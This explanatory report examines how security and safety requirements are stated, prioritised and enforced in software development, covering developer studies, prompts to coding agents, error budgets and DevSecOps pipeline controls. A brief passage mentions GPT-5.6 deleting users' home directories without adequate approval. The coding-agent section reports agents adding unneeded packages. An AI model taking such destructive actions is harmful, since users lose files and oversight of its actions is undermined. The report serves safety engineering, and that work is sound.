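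Both groups with the security instruction scored significantly higher at first than both groups without it. Simply telling developers to use AI did not help. The data date from February to June 2024, when most participants who used AI chose ChatGPT. Today's assistants are far more capable, so the experiment is better evidence of how developers use an assistant than of what an assistant can do.

Yardim and colleagues credit AI for part of the improvement since the earlier freelancer study, in which first scores averaged about 2.2 with the instruction and 0.9 without it. This is doubtful, because the nine people who received only the security instruction and reported using no AI still averaged about 3.7. The two studies also recruited on different platforms, at least five years apart, and developers may have come across better advice by 2024.

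In the group given both instructions, all 13 freelancers who used AI hashed the passwords on the first attempt, while six of the seven who did not use it left them unprotected. The assistants may have helped, but those seven had already ignored the instruction to use AI, so some of them may have read the task carelessly and missed the other instruction too.

Freelancers who received no instruction at first ended with the highest scores after they were asked to resubmit. By then their registration page worked, and only security was left to do. A late request can evidently succeed when the control is easy to add. Hashing takes a few lines of code, and a confirmation step before deletion may be similar, but a control that affects the design of the whole product would take much more work to add at the end.

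### Why an unstated requirement loses

Developers can easily overlook a quality that everyone assumes but nobody states, because testing the visible functions may not reveal that it is missing. A registration page behaves the same whether or not it hashes passwords, so registering a test user doesn't show whether they are stored securely. One student who was not given the instruction reported that the tests "worked as expected, I should have covered everything." A confirmation step before deletion is more visible than a hash, but its absence is just as easy to overlook in a demonstration where nobody deletes a folder by mistake.

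The 20 students without the instruction gave different explanations afterwards. Eight did not know that hashing and salting mattered. Three said that function was more important to them, two said that security was not part of the task, and three knew it was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. Two believed their code was secure although they had done nothing to protect the passwords, and the other two were those who had tried and failed. An instruction can help both people who do not know about a risk and people who know but assume that it is someone else's concern. Several freelancers made that assumption, and one wrote, "I cannot find it in requirements".

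An AI assistant can bring up security when the instructions don't, but the developer may still leave it out. Yardim and colleagues also watched 21 students do the task in a laboratory in 2023. One student, who had been told to use AI but given no instructions about security, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a strong hash function, and made several suggestions about how the page should work. The student adopted everything except bcrypt, and later said they would have stored the passwords securely if the work had been for a company.

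Even a stated requirement can take second place to getting the code working. In the 2018 experiment, six of the 20 students given the instruction never attempted secure storage, although the researchers had told them this was the purpose of the study. Three of the six never got the page working. In the 2023 laboratory sessions, two students given both instructions began with bcrypt, had trouble installing it and asked ChatGPT for something that needed no installation. Both ended up with a weaker method.

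Developers overestimate how much they would do without being asked. Of the 40 freelancers who received the security instruction in 2024, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway, but only six of the 40 who worked without the instruction did so. Safety teams should therefore be wary when a product team says that a requirement doesn't need to be stated.

### A request compared with silence

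The password experiments varied whether anyone stated the requirement. They do not show whether a quality framing or a constraint framing works better, because the request came with no reason, no pass mark and no penalty. In the 2018 study, students who received the instruction also knew the experiment's true purpose, which may have made them more careful. The requests to resubmit carried some authority because a client had found fault with the work, so the final scores reflect enforcement as well as wording.

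The request in the 2019 study was also weak because the supposed client accepted anything that looked like a hash, as a customer who knows little about security might. In self-determination theory, such a request provides an external motive, and some freelancers did no more than it required.

Each developer worked on one small, new piece of software with one security requirement. A product team may have dozens of requirements for a product that already exists, and adding one more could have much less effect. The researchers also judged the code when it was delivered, so the experiments measured adoption, not sustained use.

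### Asking for a plan, or for a closer look

In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) tested whether developers would think of security by themselves if they had to plan before writing code. They recruited 138 people with programming experience online and had them all write code that stores a password. They asked 61 of them to first write a specification describing how the password should be stored, including any special requirements. The request did not mention security.

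Asking people to write a specification helped only slightly. On the same scale from 0 to 7, people who had to write one averaged 1.03, compared with 0.38 for people who wrote none. The second average leaves out 43 people who said they had made a plan without being asked. Counting them with the others who weren't asked, as the random assignment requires, raises it to 0.47. The difference is still statistically significant, but 34 of the 61 people who wrote a specification on request scored zero. Planning gives developers a chance to remember requirements they already know, but it doesn't teach them new ones.

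A more specific request works better, at least for code reviewers, who check other developers' changes before a team accepts them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code with two planted security flaws. One was writing a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and the other was hashing passwords with MD5. Some reviewers received no special instructions. Others were told that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two further groups received the same information and a checklist.

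| Instructions | Found the error-log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction increased the odds of finding a flaw eightfold. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled. Neither checklist worked significantly better than the simple request, even though the short one contained only items relevant to the code. As in the password studies, attention seems to have been a large part of the problem. One reviewer who did not get the instruction and missed the error-log flaw reported looking at structure and readability "instead of security", but doubted that a different focus would have helped.

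The experiment could not measure what reviewers stop noticing when they concentrate on security, because the researchers had removed every other fault they knew of from the code. In a product team, a request to look for security flaws competes with requests to look for slow code, confusing screens and missing functions. More than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment also did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

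### Instructions to coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise whole programs, produce a growing share of software. A safety team's requirement may therefore pass through a person before it reaches a model. In the study by Yardim and colleagues, some developers pasted the security instruction into the assistant word for word, others rephrased it, and some passed on only part of the task, so the requirement could be lost before it reached the assistant.

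In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) gave security requirements directly to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent built 100 web applications twice from the same descriptions, once with an added paragraph of security requirements and once without. The paragraph was labeled "mandatory" and named specific measures, such as hashing passwords with a strong, salted algorithm and keeping secrets out of the code. Automated scanners then checked all 400 applications.

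With the paragraph, the scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%), and the reduction was similar for both agents. In the code the agents wrote themselves, the number of serious problems fell from 103 to 54. Like the freelancers of 2019, agents in 2026 thus leave out some protections they are able to add. Most of the improvement came from routine settings that scanners detect easily, and nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit the reported problems.

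As a side effect, the paragraph roughly doubled the average number of outside software packages that an application directly depended on, from about 3 to more than 6. Serious known flaws in these packages rose from 198 to 344 across all the applications. The rate per package did not go up, so the increase came from using more packages, not worse ones on average. Some of the added packages were unnecessary. For applications with no users or accounts, the agents added a package for logins or sessions in 36 of 38 cases with the paragraph, compared with 17 of 38 without it. The agents treated each named measure as a feature to build, whether or not the application needed it. If a safety team wrote "add a confirmation step before deletion" into a standard instruction, an agent might add one to a program that deletes nothing. Describing the harm to prevent, and when the rule applies, should reduce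 that risk.

Andročec compared including the paragraph with omitting it, so the experiment cannot show whether the word "mandatory" made any difference. The paragraph was also long and prescriptive, and Andročec notes that only a comparison with a neutral paragraph of the same length could separate the effect of its security content from that of giving the agent more instructions.

Other tests suggest that content matters more than phrasing. In *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a study of AI-written browser extensions, rephrasing the description of what an extension should do, or changing the general instructions to the model, did not significantly reduce security flaws. Naming specific requirements, such as not sending data to outsiders and checking where input comes from, gave more promising results. However, the rephrasing test used only one extension, so it could easily have missed a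 modest effect.

General instructions to write secure code have done little. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five models on 50 programming tasks each, with and without an instruction to follow best security practices and guard against one common type of error. With the instruction, the average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of about ten programs out of 250. One model did slightly worse. The models with published results in this comparison, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, and newer ones may respond better. Andročec cites an earlier benchmark, BaxBench, in which a general security reminder helped models that reason at length before answering but not the others.

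Instructions also seem to matter less when an agent changes existing software. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 186 requests for new features in real open-source projects. According to Andročec, only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure, and hints about likely vulnerabilities did not solve the problem. Andročec suggests that instructions work best when an agent starts from nothing and still has to choose the basic settings, which someone has already chosen in an existing project. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different agents and measures of security, so the difference in their results could have other causes.

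The surrounding code may be part of the explanation. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents wrote more secure code when nearby code already guarded against the relevant weakness, even without being told to imitate it. Telling them to follow existing conventions increased the influence of nearby code and made them more sensitive to insecure code in real projects. A style instruction can therefore work against a security requirement in the same prompt. Safety teams that write instructions for agents have good reason to also repair the code those agents will copy.

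## How product teams rank a quality goal against a hard limit

Once written down, a requirement usually goes into the product backlog, the list where most software teams keep their planned work. The backlog mixes new functions with requirements such as speed and security, and the product manager sorts it by value. Its items are short and informal, and according to *From Backlog Items to Security Guidance* (2026), their security implications usually appear in the free text, with no label or field of their own. A manager sorting the list will see how "let the assistant tidy folders" would benefit customers, but may not notice that customers could lose files as a result.

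Even when everyone agrees on how much safety matters, the product can change depending on whether the team ranks a confirmation step against other work as a quality goal or exempts it from ranking as a hard limit.

### Quality requirements in the queue

In software research, a quality requirement describes how well a product works rather than what it does. Security, speed and ease of use are examples. One developer told Hermann and colleagues, "functionality, performance, security. That's the order." Seven of the 26 participants in that study blamed customers, who saw no business value in security features. In regulated fields, developers had to give some security features a higher priority to comply with the law.

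*An Empirical Study on Decision making for Quality Requirements* (Olsson, Wnuk and Gorschek, 2018) uses records of actual decisions, which are less dependent on memory than interviews. It examines the database in which a large maker of hand-held devices logged proposed features from 2010 to 2015. Only 196 of the 4,446 features, or 4.4%, were mainly about a quality, most often performance or security. Of the 155 quality features that reached a product manager, the company completed 98, or 63%, compared with 65% of all features. Quality features were therefore rare mainly because people seldom proposed them, although developers may also have dealt with some qualities inside ordinary features.

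Acceptance was lower while the company was growing fast, when it completed only 7 of 18 quality features. From 2013, management named certain qualities, such as battery life, in a written directive on what products should include. From then on, product managers completed 73% of the quality features covered by the directive and 64% of the rest, a gap that chance could easily explain. The figure for the rest drops to 60% if it includes the years before 2013, when no quality feature was covered.

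Olsson and colleagues interviewed four senior employees, who gave the directive more credit than the figures support. All four considered battery life the most important quality of the products. It had been a problem for years, but no one team was responsible for fixing it because every part of the software affected it. Individual projects kept trying to improve it but had little success until management made it a priority. A confirmation step could have the same problem if one team builds the assistant, another the file system and a third the settings page.

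Product teams sometimes drop quality requirements they have already accepted. *Quality Requirements in Industrial Practice* (Berntsson Svensson, Gorschek and colleagues, 2011) reports interviews with a product manager and a project leader at each of 11 companies in Sweden. On average, the interviewees estimated that projects dropped 19% of accepted quality requirements. The number is rough, since at one company the product manager's estimate was 60% and the project leader's was 3%. The main reasons were poor cost estimates, a lack of resources and the lower priority given to quality than to functions. One project leader said that removing quality requirements allowed the team to deliver on time.

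Few people seem to check the later consequences of dropping a requirement. At nine of the 11 companies, the product manager described some analysis of the consequences, but the project leader said there was none. Berntsson Svensson and colleagues traced the problem to planning, where companies did not treat qualities as hard requirements from the start.

The pressure also affects how well a control works for its users. For *How Does Usable Security (Not) End Up in Software Products* (2022), Gutfleisch, Acar and colleagues interviewed 25 software professionals about usable security in their teams. Ten mentioned lack of time as an obstacle, eight lack of budget and eight a "functionality first" attitude. Teams that made security features easy to use often had usable security as a business goal. This suggests that a quality framing can succeed if the company already competes on that quality,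 though companies that set such goals may also have more money and experts.

Teams can keep safety problems from competing with features by treating them as defects, but then they may act only on the problems somebody finds. Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) followed a software group after security consultants had tested its product and trained its staff. The group fixed the reported flaws during its regular repair period but did not change how it developed features. Members agreed that something should change, yet defended the structure that prevented it. At one company in the study by Lopez and colleagues, automated tests ran every week, and the manager responsible for security either had a fault fixed at once or put it in the backlog, depending on its severity. The company thus treated serious faults almost as breaches of a hard limit, while minor ones competed with features.

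### A weighted sum and a threshold

A numerical example shows the difference between a goal and a limit. Suppose a team can release one of three versions of the file-deletion assistant. Version A asks the user before every change to a file, version B asks before every deletion, and version C asks only before deleting a whole folder. Each version has a product value, V, and a safety score out of 100, S.

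If safety is a quality goal, the team chooses the version with the highest V + wS, where V is product value, S is the safety score, and w is the amount of product value the team would give up for one more point of safety. If safety is a hard limit, the team rules out every version with S below a threshold, here 90, and chooses the one with the highest V from the rest.

With w = 0.5, the sums are 50 for A, 50.5 for B and 49 for C, so the team chooses B. A team using the hard limit would also choose B, because the limit rules out C and B has more value than A. An observer could not tell from this decision which rule the team was using.

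Suppose a developer proposes version D, which asks as rarely as C and can also tidy the user's whole computer overnight. Customers would love it, and it scores the same as C for safety.

| Version | V | S | V + 0.5S | V + 0.7S | V + 0.9S | Meets a limit of 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 96 | 50 | 69.2 | 88.4 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 91 | 50.5 | 68.7 | 86.9 | Yes |
| C | 9 | 80 | 49 | 65 | 81 | No |
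| D | 15 | 80 | 55 | 71 | 87 | No |

At the old weight of 0.5, D ranks first with 55. Under the limit, B is still the choice, because D's extra value doesn't raise its safety score.

The team cannot get B back by changing the weight on safety, w. B beats D only if 5 + 91w is greater than 15 + 80w, so w must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. B beats A only if 5 + 91w is greater than 2 + 96w, so w must be below 0.6. No weight meets both conditions. A and D tie when 2 + 96w equals 15 + 80w, at w = 0.8125. D wins below that weight and A wins above it.

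This happens because a version can't have the highest weighted sum if a blend of two others would match its safety and exceed its value. Mixing 11 parts of A with 5 parts of D gives a safety score of 91, the same as B's, and a value of about 6.1, compared with B's 5. Nobody could build that blend, but at any weight its sum is higher than B's and lies between those of A and D, so at least one of them beats B. The team could fix this by giving each safety point below 90 far more weight than each point above it, but that would effectively be a hard limit.

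A safety team that asks for "more weight" on safety may therefore not get what it expected, because a small increase changes nothing and a large one replaces the bold version with the most cautious one, which customers may hate. No fixed weight rules D out permanently, since D would win again if it became popular enough. If D's value rose from 15 to 25, the team would need a weight above 1.44 to keep it out.

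Whether this is a fault depends on whether product value can make up for the harm. If the same people get the benefit and bear the risk, and they know about both, they might reasonably choose D. A limit of 90 would also reject a version that scored 89 for safety and 100 for value, which seems perverse. The case for the limit is stronger when the company and millions of users benefit while a few users lose their folders, because adding the two scores together assumes that one group's convenience can make up for another group's loss.

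The limit loses information too. A and B both pass, so the limit gives the team no reason to prefer A, though A is five points safer. Under the limit alone, even a version with B's value and a safety score of 99 would rank no higher than B. The choice also depends on the threshold. The team would pick A at 92 and D at 80. A company that sets a limit still has to judge how much safety is worth, but it does so when no particular launch is at stake.

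### Error budgets

A widely used compromise comes from site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping online services running. In Google's *In Conversation*, vice-president Ben Treynor Sloss describes the field as the result of asking a software engineer to design the operations side of a business. Site reliability engineers look after services that other teams develop, and Treynor Sloss (2017) explains in *Tenets of SRE* that they follow written rules when dealing with those teams.

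The compromise is the error budget, the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. If the target is 99.9% uptime, the service may be down 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. The product team can use those minutes for risky releases. If two releases each cause 15 minutes of failure, 13.2 minutes remain. Once the budget is used up, the usual policy is to hold back new features and work on reliability until the service meets its target again.

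The product team ranks its work by value until the budget runs out, as it would under a goal, and then puts reliability first, as it would under a limit. Reliability engineers do not have to oppose each launch, and developers know beforehand what will stop one. The budget also gives developers a self-interested reason to care about reliability, because every careless release uses up downtime they could have risked on a bolder one. But they have little reason to do better than 99.9%, since they gain nothing from unused minutes.

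Error budgets suit temporary failures that do little lasting harm. A user who cannot open a document for ten minutes can usually open it afterwards, but a deleted folder may be gone for good. If an assistant carried out two million deletions a month with a budget of one unapproved deletion in 10,000, the company would be accepting 200 unapproved deletions every month. Two Google engineers, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), argue in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX, that some losses, including data loss and privacy breaches, call for "error budgets of zero".

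No amount of testing can confirm that a product meets a hard limit of zero failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean test runs, and ruling out failure entirely would take infinitely many. The team has to find another reason to believe that the product will not cause the loss.

### Safety as a constraint on behaviour

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, and not to any single part. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when nothing adequately controls how the parts interact, even if each part works as designed. Engineers should therefore identify the constraints that the system's behaviour must respect and build controls to enforce them. Google's reliability engineers have adopted STAMP.

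Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the approach with a 2021 outage. One of Google's automated programs reduced the computing resources reserved for any service that seemed to be using less than its share. Its safety requirement was that it must not cut a service's share below what the service needed. Faulty data made a critical service look less busy than it was, so the program, working as designed, calculated a smaller share. The program waited several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could object, but nobody received notice, and the cut caused a major outage.

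For those weeks the system was in what Leveson calls a hazard state, one that leads to a loss if circumstances turn bad enough. Engineers who look for hazard states have much longer to act than those who wait for failures. An assistant that can delete files without approval is in a hazard state from the day it is released, even if it has not yet deleted anything important. A safety team can point to that state when a product manager replies that no user has complained.

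Written this way, the requirement is that the assistant must not delete a file unless the user has approved that deletion. The next step is to identify how the control could go wrong, using only the method's four categories of failure. The assistant could delete without asking, ask about the wrong folder, ask after the deletion has begun, or treat an approval as still valid for later deletions. A developer can design against each of these failures, but can't work out what to build from a safety score of 91.

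The method also directs attention to the information behind a decision. If GPT-5.6 had written its own confirmation question before it mistakenly deleted home directories, it might have asked to clear a temporary folder, and the user would probably have agreed. A safer design would use a separate program to list the files a command would affect and show that list to the user.

Google's evidence for the method is encouraging but incomplete. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, analyses that each took a few engineer-weeks found hundreds of scenarios that could have caused harm. Both advocate the approach at their own company, and they do not report how many outages it prevented or what another method would have found. Google also fixed many of the problems through its regular planning process, so even a requirement that begins as a constraint may have to wait behind other work.

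### How goals and limits fail

A quality goal fails through discounting, the habit of giving less weight to uncertain or distant benefits. The extra clicks of a confirmation step start on the first day, while the loss it prevents may be months away. As a release date approaches, a team can lower the goal's weight without anyone deciding that lost files matter less. In the example, even without D, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.35 is enough for C to beat B, by 37 to 36.85. Discounting may explain why Berntsson Svensson and colleagues' interviewees dropped requirements to deliver on time. Good short-term figures can have the same effect, as when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in April 2025 that did well in A/B tests, despite some testers' misgivings.

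A limit fails most openly when someone waives it. Companies need to allow waivers, because a limit on deletions could otherwise hold up an urgent security repair. But getting a waiver takes time and argument and hurts the manager's reputation, and the manager can weigh that trouble against the value of the release. In the example, D is worth ten points more than B, so a manager who can get a waiver for less than ten points' worth of trouble will ship D, and the limit becomes another term in the sum. An automated gate adds to the trouble, because somebody has to override it on the record.

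Teams can also abandon a limit. At one company in the study by Lopez and colleagues, developers had added audits that linked every code change to a named person, to protect against malicious insiders. The audits slowed progress, and the teams dropped them.

Gaming a limit means improving the measurement without improving safety. If the limit counts unapproved deletions, a product team can meet it by asking for approval so often that users click "yes" without reading. The count falls to zero, but people still lose folders. This can also happen in good faith. Gutfleisch and colleagues describe five companies with a strong focus on security and their own security experts. Only one had a designer actively involved, and they found no specific measures for testing usability in this group. Such a company could meet its limit and never learn that its confirmation step did not work. To guard against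 this, a safety team could count the deletions that users regret, whether or not they approved them.

Minimal compliance is harder to object to, because the team does exactly what the limit requires. A version with a value of 5.5 and a safety score of 90 would rank above B, so a team that cares only about value will give up any margin above the limit. A developer at the company that had dropped its audits told Lopez and colleagues that, after a larger firm took it over, staff went from thinking about how to make a system secure in practice to thinking about compliance. Raising the limit each time a team exceeds it is a poor remedy, because teams learn to hide their margin.

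A company can instead keep the limit and use the weighted sum to rank the versions that pass. With a limit of 90 and a weight of 0.7, A beats B by 69.2 to 68.7, and D is excluded. The team then has a reason to go beyond the minimum. Deadline pressure can still reduce the weight, but the team can lose only the margin above 90.

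## Pipeline checks and safe defaults in DevSecOps

A hard limit protects users only if somebody checks each release against it. In DevSecOps, automated checks do much of this checking in the pipeline, the series of steps that turns a developer's change into a released product. A control can be advice, a warning, a gate or a safe default. Records from large companies suggest that the form it takes strongly affects what developers do, though most of those companies were describing their own tools.

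### One change on its way to release

Suppose a developer adds a backup feature to the file-deletion assistant so that users can recover deleted folders, but makes three mistakes. The developer pastes the backup service's access key into the code, hashes users' data with the outdated MD5 function, and lets the assistant delete a backup without asking.

The first check comes when a developer sends code to the company's shared repository. GitHub's push protection looks for text in the format of known access keys and blocks the transfer if it finds any. The developer can remove the key and try again. According to GitHub (2022), which sells the feature to companies, the developer can also bypass the block without anyone else's approval by marking the key as a false alarm, a test case or a real problem to fix later. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, tells developers in its training page *Examine GitHub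 Push Protection* that they must justify a bypass and still replace an exposed key. A company can instead choose "delegated bypass", in which someone else reviews each request. According to GitHub (2024), the company can then see how many requests people made and how long the reviews took on average.

Next, the pipeline builds the product and scans the code. Static analysis tools check code for patterns that often cause trouble, without running it. In *FaaSGuard* (2025), a prototype pipeline with separate checks for code, builds and live operation, one such tool flagged a project for hashing user data with MD5. The developer can switch to a stronger function or mark the hash as having no security purpose. Marking it clears the warning whether or not the claim is true.

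A standard scanner would probably miss the third mistake, because the code has no flaw in itself and the product only lacks an approval step. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research, lists threat modelling (working out in advance what could go wrong) among the practices that teams have struggled to automate. The team could write its own test, in which the assistant tries to delete a backup without approval and the build fails if the deletion succeeds, but only after someone has thought of the requirement.

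A colleague usually reviews a code change before release, and Google also enforces this step automatically. According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an article about Google's methods, software for sensitive roles typically cannot run unless a trusted system built it from code that a second person reviewed. In an emergency, engineers can bypass this check with a "break-glass" procedure that leaves a record for auditors.

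### How many firms check every change

The developer learns of these mistakes quickly only if the checks run on every change. *Advancing DevSecOps in SMEs* (2025) surveyed 405 people in small and medium-sized firms. While 68% said their firm had fully implemented DevSecOps, only 12% said it scanned for security problems every time a developer committed a change. Another 24% reported daily scans and 37% weekly ones. If these figures cover the same respondents, at most 18% of those who claimed full implementation worked at firms that scanned every commit. With a weekly scan, colleagues may build on the backup feature for days before anyone learns about the MD5 function.

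The 68% does not show how common DevSecOps is. The researchers recruited through a survey company and accepted only people with DevSecOps experience, which left out most people at firms that had never tried it.

The survey also asked about obstacles, and the two most common answers were technical complexity (41%) and cultural resistance (38%). Even in a random sample of 405 people, each figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The two answers also overlap. If developers ignore a scanner that raises ten false alarms a day, a manager may describe that as cultural resistance when the cause is a poor tool.

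### Four forms of the same control

The missing confirmation step could enter the pipeline in any of the four forms.

| Form | What happens to the backup feature | Who decides | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A guideline tells developers to ask before any deletion | Each developer, every time | The developer forgets, or does not see that the rule applies |
| Warning | A tool comments that the code deletes files without approval | The developer and the reviewer | People stop reading the comments |
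| Gate | The build stops until the code asks first | Whoever can grant an exception | People obtain exceptions or find a way round |
| Safe default | The standard deletion function always asks | The team that maintains the function | Someone deletes files by another route |

Safety advice protects a product only if every developer follows it every time. Suppose a large product has 300 places where a developer could make a safety mistake, and developers get each one right 99.5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 300 right is only 22%. Google's engineers think such rules are also hard to follow because they depend on code that the developer has never seen. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* gives the example of a programmer who knows the rule against using freed memory but breaks it by freeing memory that seems to be no longer in use, while another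 part of the program still relies on it. In the Google technical report *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025) concludes that educating developers and finding bugs afterwards have not reduced such flaws to an acceptable level.

Warnings put the advice next to the code, but developers often don't act on them. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a research survey, describes a study of 30 open-source Java projects in which developers never addressed 56% of the security warnings. Some of those warnings were false, so ignoring them was sometimes correct. Another study in the survey found much more engagement in projects where a security engineer or an interested developer was responsible for the findings, though those teams may have cared more about security from the start.

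*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes several ways the company tried to deliver warnings to developers. Google began in 2006 with a dashboard of bugs that a tool found each night, but developers rarely opened it because it was outside their usual work. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

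Developers seem much more likely to fix findings that arrive while they are still working on the code. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, by Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, reports that engineers fixed 70% of the findings that appeared during code review and 0% of those on a separate list. Part of this gap may come from what Google's engineers call a "survivor effect", in which testing and review have already removed the worst faults from older code. Google developers judged that 74% of the problems flagged while they were building their code were real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the repository.

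Wadhams (2026), in *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration*, tried a middle approach, automatically sending scanner results to the list where developers already tracked their work. The developers liked the immediate feedback but mentioned disruption to their work. Google's week of bug reports is a reason for caution, since a finding can reach the right list and still remain unaddressed.

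Google's C++ team found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it made new checks stop the build instead. Before turning on each check, the team fixed every existing instance of the problem across the company's code. A Java team copied the method, sending ready-made fixes to the owners of each piece of code. Of the developers it surveyed, 57% were happy to receive a fix, 41% were neutral and 2% were negative. By January 2018, Google's standard C++ and Java builds had no compiler warnings. A finding either stopped the build or appeared as a comment in code review.

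Even automated review comments carried some authority at Google, because reviewers could click "Please fix" beside them and usually withheld approval until the developer had dealt with every comment. Engineers fixed thousands of problems a day "by their own choice", according to the article, but reviewers partly influenced that choice, so it is hard to credit the comments' success to good wording or timing alone.

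### What false alarms do to trust

A check that is usually right about harmless code can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner examines 500 changes a week, five of which would delete files without approval. It catches four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the other 495, or about ten, so ten of its 14 alarms are false. To keep false alarms below 10% of all alarms, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,100 harmless changes.

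Google applies that 10% threshold to comments in code review. It counts a finding as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action on it, which includes correct warnings that they ignore because they don't understand them. When "Not useful" clicks on an analyser exceed the threshold, Google switches it off until its makers improve it. In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, but these figures exclude comments that people ignored.

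At Google, a check that stops the build must meet a stricter standard than one that does not. It must produce no effective false positives, be easy to understand and fix, and concern the code's correctness rather than its style. Many serious problems cannot be detected with certainty by any tool, so under these rules they go to code review instead.

Complaints about one of Google's checks stopped after the team reworded its message and left the enforcement unchanged. The check flagged code that passed too many values to a text-formatting function that accepted only one type of placeholder. About once a week, someone complained that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. The new message stated which placeholder the function accepted, a fact the developers had lacked. This was a single case, and the team did not test the two messages side by side.

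Most accounts of why developers abandon security scanners mention false alarms. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) lists them alongside unhelpful messages, missing suggested fixes and poor pipeline integration. Google stopped an early attempt to show findings in code review partly because false alarms had made users lose confidence in the tool. These problems usually occur together, so such accounts do not show how much of the distrust comes from false alarms alone. The experiment on remembered false alarms comes closer to isolating the effect, but it was not about software tools.

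AI may reduce false alarms. In *QASecClaw* (2026), a group of AI agents reviewed a scanner's findings on a standard set of test programs and cut the false alarms from 560 to 64. The share of findings that were real rose from 69.5% to 95.1%. These figures imply that the agents also threw out about 35 real flaws, or roughly 3% of those the scanner had found. Developers might accept that loss, since those in a Microsoft survey described in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* were willing to miss some flaws in return for far fewer false alarms. The safety team may not accept it for a flaw that wipes a user's folder. *QASecClaw* also predicts that developers will trust the results more, but its experiment measured accuracy, not trust.

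### Making a flaw impossible

A safe default removes the decision that advice, warnings and gates try to influence. Google's treatment of SQL injection, an attack on databases, is an example. Programs send instructions to a database as text. If a program pastes a visitor's input into that text, an attacker can type something the database will treat as an instruction, such as one to reveal other people's records. The usual advice is to keep instructions and input separate every time.

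Google changed the database function to accept only a special type of value instead of ordinary text. Developers can create this value only from trusted pieces, such as text that is part of the program itself. If they try to add a visitor's input, they get a compiler error. They have to send the input to the database separately, where it cannot act as an instruction. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that SQL injection is now "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code.

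Google used the same approach against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a website run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. About ten years before the article, each large application such as Gmail had tens of these flaws a year. By the time of writing, the combined number for all applications that used the protected frameworks was in the low single digits. Some of the remaining risk came from old components that Google had exempted from the rules. This comparison has no control group, and other defences improved over the same years, but the decline is large.

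Many companies use the term "paved road" for a set of supported tools that makes the safe way to build something also the easiest. Google's frameworks, for example, have built-in ways to encrypt stored data and check who is making a request, so product teams don't have to work these out themselves. In this way, a small team of security engineers supports many thousands of web developers. DORA, a research programme on software teams that Google Cloud publishes, reached a related conclusion about AI coding tools. Its 2025 report attributes the greatest returns on AI to the quality of a company's internal platform and the clarity of its workflows, not to the AI tools themselves (Google, 2025).

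The safe route has to be the default to have this effect, since an optional secure function did not help the students in the password experiment who had no security instruction. For the backup feature, a framework team could write a deletion function that accepts only an approval record, which only the confirmation screen can create. Code that skipped the confirmation would not build, so the developer would not need to read a guideline or be persuaded. But an AI assistant that writes its own commands could delete files without calling the function, so the product would also need a sandbox. The safety team would still have to persuade the framework team to build the function and product teams to adopt the framework, but persuading each team once is probably easier than winning the same argument over every feature.

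Not every company can copy Google, which standardises nearly all its developer tools and writes many of them itself. A small firm can still choose languages and frameworks with safe behaviour built in.

### A safe default that was also faster

Programmers manage memory by hand in C and C++, and their mistakes cause some of the most serious security flaws. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these mistakes because its compiler rejects code that breaks its memory rules. As Android's developers moved to Rust and other memory-safe languages, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that involved memory fell from 76% to 24% over six years (Google, 2024). *Rust in Android* reports that it fell below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025).

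Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in about five million lines, which Google caught before release. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 1.1, which is still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A greater uncertainty is that people have been searching the older code for much longer, so they may find more flaws in the Rust code.

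The safer language also seemed to speed up development. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review and needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep compared only changes by Android's own developers, many of whom wrote in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But Google did not assign the language at random, so teams may have picked Rust for new, self-contained work and left C++ for the oldest and most tangled code.

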